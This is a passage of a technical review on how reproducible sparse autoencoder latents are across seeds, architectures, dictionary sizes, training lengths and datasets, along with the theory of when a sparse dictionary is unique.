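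Li's results on image models are more mixed. The latents that transfer between seeds often reconstruct more of the variance than random sets of latents, but not always. In each of three settings, Li took 640 latents and kept those whose removal had nearly the same effect as removing their match in all four other SAEs. Between 50 and 368 latents passed in each setting. In the middle layer of DINOv2, the latents that passed reconstructed more of the variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size in all five SAEs, and in SigLIP they did so in four of the five. But with a smaller dictionary on a late layer of DINOv2, they did so in only one of the five, and in two others most of the random sets did better.

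Masking measures the average effect on loss over ordinary text. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand will barely change that average, even if it is essential when it fires. A low average effect is therefore weak evidence that a latent is unimportant to a rare but dangerous behaviour.

The main reason to take unstable latents seriously is that many of them are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single SAE probably misses a number of interpretable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found many plausible explanations, but stable latents were 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect score. Scores below perfect are harder to interpret because they chose 12 of the 14 passages in each test for activating the latent, so a judge that always answered yes would score 0.86. Paulo and Belrose used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so their test is better evidence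 that unmatched latents respond to something recognisable.

Even so, being able to predict when a latent fires doesn't show that the network uses what the latent detects. As described earlier, latents trained on a random network can also get high scores. The two groups of researchers don't really contradict each other, because a latent for court citations can be easy to describe, absent from most other SAEs and almost irrelevant to the model's average performance.

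Li also tested whether several latents in the other SAE could together replace a weakly matched one. A match counted as weak if its encoder or decoder cosine was 0.7 or lower. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the other SAE's latents to the original latent's contribution, but the sum almost never reproduced the effect of removing the original. At most 11 weak matches passed this test in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048, even though the SAEs in each setting reconstructed the activations almost equally well.

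Counting latents may also be the wrong way to measure how much two such dictionaries differ, because it treats a latent that fires constantly the same as one that hardly ever fires. Suvorikova and colleagues instead weight each latent by its energy, the average of its squared activation, which lets them divide the total disagreement between two dictionaries into contributions from individual latents. Even with this weighting, a substantial part of the disagreement in larger dictionaries still came from low-energy latents.

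Gerasimov and colleagues assembled a dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often, then trained it briefly. During training, some latents moved towards directions that reappear less often. This suggests that less reproducible directions can help with reconstruction and aren't just noise. The unstable latents of different runs also occupy much the same region of activation space, which is discussed in a later section.

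### Sets of latents that change with the input

The word "instability" also has a use unrelated to seeds. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) kept the SAE fixed and changed the text to test whether the set of active latents works like a list of properties. If it does, the latents that fire on "shovel" should still fire when the shovel is yellow, along with some new ones for "yellow".

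They built 200 sequences of prompts, each starting with a plain noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and adding up to five adjectives in front of it. At every step, they recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. If S₀ is the set of active latents for the plain noun and Sₖ the set after k adjectives, the share of lost latents is

$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

so if 60 latents fire on "shovel" and 20 of them stop firing in "yellow shovel", R₁ is one third. The list-of-properties view predicts a value near zero. In practice, it was usually between 20% and 60%. It grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer, and the pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

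SAEs can behave as the list-of-properties view predicts. When Bolik and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial activations built by adding known features, the latents that fired on two features together were mostly the ones that fired on each feature alone. The overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means identical sets. So something else must explain the losses in real models.

The main results come from Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, and other types of SAE showed similar trends. This makes absorption a less likely explanation for the lost latents, although a latent for yellow tools could replace a more general one for shovels. TopK SAEs are a special case, because a new latent can only fire if another one stops. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents fired when the researchers applied the same SAE to earlier layers of the network. On the noun, around 80%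 of these had an input close to zero rather than a strongly negative one, so they seem to have faded out instead of being suppressed.

The experiment doesn't show that the SAE is at fault, because the language model may represent "shovel" differently after processing "yellow". A faithful SAE would then have to use different latents. Either way, a latent that fires on a noun by itself won't necessarily fire on the same noun in a longer description.

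Bolik and colleagues also compared the active sets with human judgements. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, but the overlap between the latents for "bird" and those for each species was essentially unrelated to these ratings. Overlap did recover broad categories, though often somewhat less well than comparing the model's own representations.

These results matter for seed comparisons that match latents by when they fire, because the outcome can depend on the choice of texts. But a loss of 20% to 60% when an adjective is added can't be compared with the share of latents that fail to return under a new seed. The lost latents had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed active, much like latents that don't reappear across seeds. We don't know whether they are the same latents, because the researchers used public language-model SAEs and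 didn't retrain them with new seeds.

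## How do architecture, sparsity and training length affect agreement?

Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a match in a second SAE of the same size, while Paulo and Belrose found only 42%. One likely reason is that the first study used L1 SAEs and the second used TopK SAEs. But the studies also differed in dictionary size, matching rule and layer, so a fair comparison requires training several kinds of SAE on the same activations.

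### Five designs on one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues did this at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in every SAE. Besides the designs described earlier, they included HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
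| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, the L1 SAE has almost no unstable latents, but it explains six percentage points less of the variance than the TopK SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

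However, worse reconstruction can't be the whole reason the L1 SAEs are stable. One L1 SAE explains nearly as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 active latents, and its unstable share is still about a ninth as large, though it uses 91 active latents per token. JumpReLU needs fewer extra latents to match TopK. With 93 active latents it explains exactly as much variance as TopK does with 80, but only 3.8% of its latents are unstable, compared with 11.8%.

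Whether the limit on active latents applies to each token (TopK) or to a whole batch (BatchTopK) makes almost no difference.

Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 and Gated SAEs on GPT-2 agreed better across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first computation.

### Why more active latents can mean less agreement

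Raising k from 32 to 80 more than doubled the unstable share of the TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as k rose on Pythia. A larger k improves reconstruction, so SAEs that reconstruct better can agree less.

A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how the opposite can happen. Suppose that all activations lie along a single direction **v**. With k = 1, an SAE can only rebuild them exactly with latents that point along **v** or directly against it. With k = 2, it can use a pair of latents that lean away from **v** on opposite sides:

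$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is perpendicular to **v**. Equal amounts of the two latents add up to a multiple of **v**, because the parts along **u** cancel. A second SAE can do the same with another perpendicular direction. The cosine between a latent from one pair and a latent from the other is then cos²θ, or 0.25 if θ is 60° and 0.03 if θ is 80°. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, yet they have no latents in common.

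An L1 penalty discourages the autoencoder from representing a single direction **v** with two latents that lean to either side of it. To rebuild an activation of size a along **v**, one latent pointing along **v** needs an activation of a, while two latents at an angle θ on either side need a combined activation of a/cos θ, which is twice as much at 60°. TopK has no such penalty. It favors a single latent only because the second could be used to represent something else, and this pressure weakens as k grows.

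The proof shows only that such solutions exist, and real activations are much more varied than a single line. But it fits Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation that stronger sparsity constraints leave fewer equally good solutions for an SAE. Their JumpReLU SAEs, which included an L1-style penalty, also fit this explanation, since the unstable share did not rise as the number of active latents went from 29 to 93. So the number of active latents seems to matter most when a fixed limit is the only constraint on them.

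Absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active (smaller k) and when training lasts longer, but agreement improves in both cases. Paulo and Belrose infer that absorption is probably not the main cause of seed dependence. That seems right, although larger dictionaries do have both worse absorption and lower agreement, as we would expect if absorption contributed to seed dependence.

### Larger dictionaries

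Larger dictionaries often agree less, though the effect varies by model and layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found their most extreme case in layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% and lowered the stable share from 51% to 32%.

Spare latents may lower agreement by giving SAEs more ways to represent the same features. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 known features. SAEs with 160 latents recovered the features well, with an average matched cosine of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. Several latents could match one feature well, and different runs learned different ones.

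Having too few latents also lowers agreement. With 800 features and 80 latents, the SAEs matched the true features at 0.75 and each other at 0.60. Song and colleagues argue that a real SAE has both problems, with more latents than it needs for some common features and too few for the rare ones.

Insufficient training may explain part of the effect. Gerasimov and colleagues used 64 active latents per token and a billion training tokens at every dictionary size. The average latent therefore fired about 3.9 million times in the smallest dictionary, but only about a million times in the largest.

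Liu has evidence that training length affects agreement. On Pythia-410M, smaller and larger dictionaries at first seemed to differ in how well they agreed across seeds. With enough training, dictionaries across a nearly eightfold range of sizes all reached between 4.3 and 4.7 times the agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreement between large dictionaries may therefore disappear with longer training.

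### How long does agreement take?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents, the least reproducible ones, fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. It was already between 8% and 10% at one billion tokens, so the last tenfold increase in training may have barely reduced it. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

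Reconstruction error levels off much sooner than agreement between seeds. Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. The error stopped improving by epoch 20, when decoder directions from different seeds still agreed no better than random ones. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs. Liu found the same delay in three Pythia models.

The leaning pairs above suggest why. If many dictionaries reconstruct the data about equally well, training can quickly reach one of them, and moving to another then reduces the error only slightly. A flat error curve is therefore poor evidence that the latents have stopped changing.

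*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with longer training, decoder directions come to agree before latents agree in when they fire and what effect they have. Agreement between decoder directions therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents behave alike.

### How much data, and which data?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted shared latents by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule:

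| Model and design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, L1 | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, L1 | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, L1 | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The small SAEs reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did, even when they shared only 2% of its latents. On Gemma, replacing the activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less of the model's predictive performance than the reference's reconstructions did.

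These figures don't measure the effect of the seed, and the SAEs probably started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three pairs of matched latents as examples, and in two of them both latents have the same index (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). With at least 16,384 latents in each dictionary, these matches would be very unlikely if the SAEs had been initialized independently.

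As described earlier, a shared initialization inflates agreement. The effect may be especially large for the L1 SAEs, because a latent that never fires hardly moves during training and would then match its counterpart almost perfectly. A shared initialization could also explain why, for the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma activations, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of latents, although very few of those pairs were similar enough to count as shared.

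It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from more varied data or from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fixed the number of optimisation steps, but also that they used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048. If each activation was used only once, the smallest SAEs would have had about a hundredth as many steps as the reference.

Their other experiment compared two ways of choosing which activations to keep. One chose them at random, and the other repeatedly added the activation farthest from those it had already chosen. The second method favours unusually large activations, and those it chose on Gemma were on average 19% to 29% longer than normal. It produced latents that a language model could describe better in 79% of comparisons, but it made reconstruction worse. The published comparisons of shared latents vary only the amount of data, so they don't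 show whether the two methods lead to different dictionaries.

### Do different designs find the same latents?

SAEs of one design may match each other across seeds and still differ from SAEs of other designs. They could also all be wrong in the same way. For example, training pushes every L1 SAE to absorb general features into specific ones, and two SAEs that make the same mistake will match. The high stability of L1 SAEs therefore doesn't prove that their latents are closer to what the network represents.

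There are few direct comparisons between designs. The table below shows the share of latents that match by nearest neighbour in one set of SAEs, each with 12,288 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2. One column is for SAEs trained on web text and the other for SAEs trained on simple children's stories.

| What differs | Web text | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed (TopK) | 55% | 56% |
| TopK and BatchTopK | 54% | 43% |
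| TopK and JumpReLU | 57% | 43% |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | 60% | 45% |
| TopK with k of 16 and 32 | 55% | 50% |
| TopK with k of 16 and 64 | 43% | 33% |

On web text, changing the design seems to reduce agreement no more than changing the seed does. But the SAEs of different designs appear to have shared a seed, unlike those in the first row, and would probably agree less if their seeds differed.

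TopK and BatchTopK show why an architecture's stability is a separate question from its agreement with other architectures. Their stability differed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, but here each has a counterpart for only about half of the other's latents.

Changing the training text made the biggest difference. SAEs trained on two broad collections of text shared 29% of their latents, but the figure fell to 6% when the children's stories replaced one of them. An SAE trained only on children's stories has little chance to learn latents for legal citations or computer code. Two published dictionaries for the same layer may therefore differ more because of their training text than because of their architecture.

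None of these comparisons pairs an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE. That pairing would be the most useful to see because the two designs differ so much in stability.

### The case for higher agreement

Song and colleagues are more optimistic about SAEs than Paulo and Belrose. They argue that well-chosen designs and settings can give high agreement, and that researchers should report it routinely. Their evidence comes from seven designs, each trained on 500 million tokens with two or three seeds. The dictionaries had 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma 2 2B. The scores are PW-MCC, the average absolute cosine between matched decoder directions:

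| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

P-Anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into something closer to a count of active latents.

Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each design and kept the one with the highest agreement, so the scores show what is attainable rather than what is typical. For TopK on Pythia, the best k was 20, the smallest they tried, which fits the earlier results. On Gemma, however, a k of 80 gave higher agreement than 20 or 40, so a smaller k isn't always better.

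Song and colleagues expect SAEs to agree less when k, the number of latents active at once, is too small, because the SAE then has to merge or ignore features, or too large, because near-duplicate latents then compete. In a test on artificial data with eight active features, TopK SAEs recovered the features best when k was also eight. Recovery fell sharply below that value and gradually above it. This is weak support because the data had only eight dimensions, so eight latents can usually reconstruct any point even if they don't match the true features.

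The ranking is harder to reconcile with the other studies, since L1 SAEs come last here and first in the GPT-2 comparison. Latents that rarely or never fire seem to explain much of the difference. Song and colleagues found many of them in their L1 SAEs, and these latents match poorly across seeds because they learn little. Choi and colleagues similarly found that, as they made an artificial-data task harder, existing designs agreed less across seeds, often with more dead or duplicated latents.

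Dead latents would have to make up roughly half of the dictionary to bring the average down to 0.47 on their own, assuming that the working latents matched as well as TopK's and the dead ones matched only at the chance level of about 0.14. By contrast, the most stable L1 SAE on GPT-2 had an unstable share of 0.3%, so only about 50 of its 16,384 latents could have been dead. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive dead latents. They also fixed the length of the decoder directions during training, whereas Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs included the length of each direction in the penalty.

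The L1 SAEs also did badly on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97, while the L1 SAEs reached 0.72 and then fell to 0.63. By a rough calculation, random directions would score about 0.6. An L1 SAE that ends up barely better than chance on such a small problem has probably not trained properly, so I don't think these results show that L1 penalties cause disagreement. "L1 SAE" and "JumpReLU SAE" each cover several training recipes, and the recipe can matter as much as the type of SAE.

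A score of 0.82 does not necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the two are partly different measurements. A pair of latents with a cosine of 0.6 contributes 0.6 to the average but doesn't count as shared. In one pair of Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, 83% of matched latents had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could pass the usual threshold of 0.7. That upper limit is fairly close to the 75% average chance of a match that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2, also by matching latents on decoder direction alone.

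But Paulo and Belrose's SAEs really did agree less. Even for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed, the average cosine similarity was only 0.72. These SAEs had dictionaries twice as large, were trained on a feedforward block instead of the residual stream, and weren't tuned for agreement.

Rare latents account for many of the poor matches. Song and colleagues grouped the matched TopK latents by how often they fired. The 33 most frequent pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, while the 127 rarest, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, averaged 0.51. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone searching a dictionary for a rare behaviour.

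## Does theory predict a single correct dictionary?

If there is a single best dictionary and dictionaries disagree only because training is imperfect, better training should bring them together. Two runs on the same data can end up with different dictionaries for three reasons. Several dictionaries may reach the same lowest loss. Training may get stuck at an inferior dictionary, and which one may depend on the seed. Or the encoder may be too simple to compute the best code for each activation, so training settles on a dictionary that suits the encoder.

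A better optimiser can help a training run escape a poor solution, and a better encoder can compute better codes. But if several dictionaries score equally well on the objective, only a different objective or different data can make one score better than the others.

### Ties and traps

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an SAE has more latents than the data have features, many dictionaries reach zero loss, and some of these have no latent that matches a true feature. The leaning pairs in the previous section are a small example of this.

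But training doesn't necessarily find these bad solutions. Tang and colleagues built artificial activations from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on them. A TopK SAE closely matched 85% of the features, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

They also give an example of where training could get stuck. Suppose an SAE has two latents and the data has two features at right angles. One latent fires on both features and reconstructs each as the point halfway between them, (½, ½), while the other never fires. The total squared error is 1, although one latent per feature would reduce it to zero. No small change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone lowers the error. Such points exist for every way of grouping features under shared latents that an encoder can produce. They may not be true local minima, because changing the encoder and decoder together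 might still lower the error.

Practitioners often restart latents that have stopped firing. When Tang and colleagues did this on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower, which suggests that ordinary training does get stuck. They didn't test whether restarting also makes different seeds agree.

The proofs use a simplified loss in which features occur one at a time, which is accurate only when the average number of active features per input is well below one. Real SAEs use dozens of latents per token, and even the artificial data had up to ten active features on average.

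Suboptimal local minima disappear in extremely wide dictionaries. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, for an L1 objective, every local minimum is global once there are n(n+1)/2 latents for n training activations, or 500,500 latents for just 1,000 activations. Different solutions can still have the same loss, because two latents that point the same way can divide their activity in any proportion without changing it.

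### When is a sparse code unique?

Start with a simpler problem, in which the dictionary is known and only the code is missing. The answer depends on the dictionary's spark, which Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, define as the size of the smallest set of linearly dependent directions. These are directions that add up to zero with suitable weights, some of which may be negative. If at most k latents can be active, every code is unique when

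$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k$$

If two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero.

For example, take three directions in a plane, at 0°, 60° and 120°. Any two are independent, but **d**₂ = **d**₁ + **d**₃, so the spark is 3. With one active latent, every code is unique. With two, the same activation can have two codes:

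$$\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 = 2\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_3$$

An L1 penalty is lower for the code on the left, which has a total activation of 2 instead of 3. TopK with k = 2 does not favor either code.

In 768 dimensions, random directions almost certainly have a spark of 769, however many there are, which satisfies the condition for up to 384 active latents. But a single pair of identical or exactly opposite latents lowers the spark to 2. Near-duplicates don't lower it, but they let very different codes produce almost the same activation, which matters whenever reconstruction is imperfect.

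Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also intractable, so researchers rely on simpler tests. One uses the highest absolute cosine between any two latents. Even in the lenient form that Wang and colleagues give, this cosine must be below 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of active latents. With 64 active latents, the limit is about 0.016. But among any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.035, so no dictionary of that size can pass the test, whether or not its codes are unique.

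### When is the dictionary unique?

If the dictionary is unknown too, the data must also contain enough different combinations of latents. In the simplest case, only one latent is active at a time, so every activation lies on one of N lines through the origin, and those lines are the dictionary.

If each input activates two latents, the data for each pair fills a plane. If "blue" occurs with "square" in some inputs and with "circle" in others, the two planes meet in a single line, which must be the direction of "blue". But if "blue" only occurred with "square", the data would fill one plane without showing which two directions in it are the features. If activations can be negative, any two non-parallel directions in the plane can reconstruct the data.

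*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) extends this to any number k of active latents. Suppose the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the data include k + 1 random examples of every combination of k latents. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with k active latents is the true one, apart from the order and scaling of its latents.

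With 16 latents and three active, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 examples, or four per combination, are enough. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. The GPT-2 dictionaries of that size in the seed comparison were trained on a billion tokens, far fewer than one per combination.

These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. According to *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016), some or all of the true directions can be recovered from noisy data even if the spark condition fails, the assumed dictionary is too large, or far fewer combinations occur. These conditions are closer to those of a real SAE, and the result is consistent with the seed experiments, in which only part of a dictionary reappears.

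### Can a TopK SAE meet these conditions?

Song and colleagues apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. They argue that two such SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary if three conditions hold. First, at most k latents are active on each input, which TopK guarantees. Second, the reconstruction error is zero on data that include a rich enough set of combinations. Third, decoding any code with k active latents and then encoding the result returns the original code.

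The round trip, in which decoding a code and encoding the result returns the original code, implies the spark condition. If two codes produced the same activation, the encoder could not recover both, because it returns only one code per activation. The round trip is a separate condition from zero reconstruction error, although Wang and colleagues summarise the argument as though it followed from zero error.

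The usual encoder can't recover every latent's value exactly from the decoder's output when there are more latents than dimensions and k is at least 2. Suppose latents 1 and 2 are both active, and latent 2 becomes stronger while latent 1 stays the same. The encoder must still return the same value for latent 1, so latent 1's encoder weights must be perpendicular to latent 2's decoder direction. The same is true of every other pair, and a space of d dimensions can have only d latents that meet this requirement.

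Dorrell describes a similar limit for L1 SAEs. A standard encoder can compute the best codes when the decoder directions are all perpendicular, which allows at most d latents in d dimensions. It sometimes can too when no two directions have a positive cosine, which allows at most 2d. For GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the 2d limit is 1,536 latents.

In practice, Song and colleagues require only an approximate round trip, but the theorem gives no bound on how much disagreement an approximate one allows. Real SAEs also have substantial reconstruction error, and nobody can check whether the data include the required combinations. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as confirmation of the theorem.

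The earlier experiment on artificial data, where a TopK SAE recovered 16 known features almost perfectly, is still encouraging. The cited version of the theorem calls for 940,800 specially chosen codes in this setting. The experiment used only 50,000 codes, but they were random, and 2,240 random codes are enough.

### One dictionary, two sets of codes

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still encode the same input differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore call an SAE identifiable only if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same code for each input, ignoring the order and sign of the latents.

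A stable dictionary does not guarantee that two encoders will use the same latents. In the simplest form of the proof, four latents lie in a plane, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and two can be active at once. You can rebuild the point (1, 1) from one unit each of the first two, or from 0.75 of each of the last two. Every other point in the plane also has a code from either pair, so one encoder can use only the first pair and another only the second, and both will reconstruct everything equally well.

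This result shows only that such dictionaries exist, though Nelson and colleagues call it an impossibility theorem. All the latents in the construction lie in a k-dimensional space, unlike those in a trained dictionary. Many of the alternative codes also need negative activations, which an ordinary SAE can't produce. For example, rebuilding (1, 0) from the last two latents requires an activation of about −0.75 on one of them.

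Their positive result avoids the need to consider every possible combination of latents. It only restricts the combinations that occur in the data. For any code **z** that uses latents active on either of two inputs, the dictionary must roughly preserve its length:

$$\Big|\,\|D\mathbf{z}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{z}\|^2\,\Big| \le \delta\,\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$$

For two latents, the smallest possible δ is the absolute value of their cosine, so the condition rules out near-duplicates, whether they are used on the same input or on different ones. The data must also include varied combinations, much as in the "blue" example, and the k activations in each combination must vary freely. If two SAEs meet these conditions and both have low reconstruction error on almost every input, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero as the error does.

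While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof checker, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about free variation was too weak, and replaced it. The new assumption can fail when k active latents represent fewer than k independent quantities. They regard this case as pathological, but a curved feature can easily produce it. For example, if a feature represents years along a curve, two neighbouring latents may both fire for 1919. If the feature's strength is fixed, their two activations represent only one quantity, the year.

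### A proposed remedy

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE. The first lets activations be negative and keeps the k largest by absolute value (AbsTopK), so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second adds a penalty that pushes latents likely to fire together towards right angles with each other. They call an SAE with the first two changes an iSAE. The third gives the encoder five steps, so that it can correct its first estimate.

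The table shows how well pairs of SAEs with different seeds agreed, on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions and on Pythia-160M. After latents are matched by decoder direction, overlap is the number active in both SAEs on an input divided by the number active in at least one.

| Design | Overlap, artificial | Decoder cosine, artificial | Overlap, Pythia | Decoder cosine, Pythia | Error, Pythia |
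|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

Two TopK SAEs with 40 active latents each and an overlap of 0.40 share about 23 of those latents on a typical token. This is much less agreement than a decoder cosine of 0.81 suggests.

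On the artificial data, the better encoder works almost perfectly. It produces stable codes from a stable dictionary, so the weaker encoder was clearly the obstacle there. TopK scores poorly partly because of the data, which contain negative coefficients. An ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents for each direction to represent them.

On Pythia, most of the improvement comes from allowing negative activations. Adding the penalty then reduces the overlap on Pythia but raises it on the image model DINOv2. The five-step encoder gives the lowest reconstruction error on both models, but also the lowest overlap and decoder cosine. So on real activations, neither version of the iSAE beats TopK on all three measures.

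Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is mainly that training gets stuck. But seeds could also disagree because several dictionaries work equally well, and a more flexible encoder can increase the number that do. Comparing the final losses of different seeds would help distinguish these explanations, because stuck runs should often end at different losses, while runs that find equally good dictionaries should end at the same loss.

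### Why a parent and child can't both survive

The results so far concern whether an SAE would recover a true dictionary that is assumed to exist. Dorrell instead asks what properties any dictionary must have if it minimises the L1 objective, without assuming a true dictionary. He leaves out the encoder and assumes that every activation gets its best possible code.

His main condition compares each latent's direction with what the other latents do while it is off. In general, the negated cosines between the latent and the others must lie in the convex hull of the others' normalised activations on those inputs. (The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains a set of points.) With two latents, the hull is just an interval:

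$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\min_{f_1=0} u_2,\ \max_{f_1=0} u_2\right], \qquad u_2 = \frac{f_2}{\text{mean}(f_2)} - 1$$

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two latents' activations and θ is the angle between their directions. The normalised activation u₂ is −1 when latent 2 is off and averages zero over all inputs.

Suppose latent 2 fires on 1% of tokens, always with the same strength and independently of latent 1. While latent 1 is off, u₂ ranges from −1 to 99, so any angle is allowed. If the two latents are never off together, the lower end of that range rises above −1, which rules out directions that are too similar.

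Suppose latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the interval shrinks to the single point −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents can coexist only if they point in the same direction.

You can see why by moving a little of the parent's work to the child. With **d**ₚ and **d**꜀ as the parent's and child's directions, this leaves the reconstruction unchanged:

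$$f_p\,\mathbf{d}_p + f_c\,\mathbf{d}_c = (f_p - \varepsilon f_c)\,\mathbf{d}_p + f_c\,(\mathbf{d}_c + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{d}_p)$$

The parent's penalty falls by εf꜀. The child's new direction is longer by about ε cos θ, so rescaling it to length one raises the child's penalty by εf꜀ cos θ. The net saving is

$$\varepsilon f_c\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

which is positive unless the directions are identical. This only works because the parent is active whenever the child is. If "labrador" ever fired alone, the parent's activation would have to become negative there.

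When this trade is complete, the "dog" latent stops firing on labradors and the "labrador" latent includes the dog direction as well, which is called absorption. If every breed gets its own latent, the general latent disappears, which is called splitting. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the other breeds". In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive, and mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular directions meet the condition as long as some inputs activate none of them.

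The condition doesn't determine which dog breeds get their own latents. A dictionary with a separate latent for labradors and another with a separate latent for huskies can both meet it, so a training run could produce either, depending on the seed.

Dorrell tested the condition on an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2. Among the 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, he found no violations in about 14 million ordered pairs. The condition is easy to meet, because a single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough. But 146 pairs violated it when he applied the same SAE to activations from four layers earlier.

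Violations also appeared when he changed the text. One latent responded to foreign words in English text, so on French Wikipedia it fired almost everywhere and became the parent of several grammar latents. Whether a set of latents is optimal therefore depends on the data. This fits the earlier finding that changing the training text alters a dictionary more than changing its design does.

Meeting the condition doesn't prove that a dictionary is optimal. The derivation also applies only to the L1 objective, although TopK training favors absorption too, for a different reason described earlier.

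### One latent for each ray

With this same penalty and no limit on the number of latents, the best dictionary never needs more than one active latent per activation. Suppose two latents with different directions are active on one activation. As in the earlier example of absorption, a single latent pointing in the activation's direction can reconstruct it equally well with a lower penalty.

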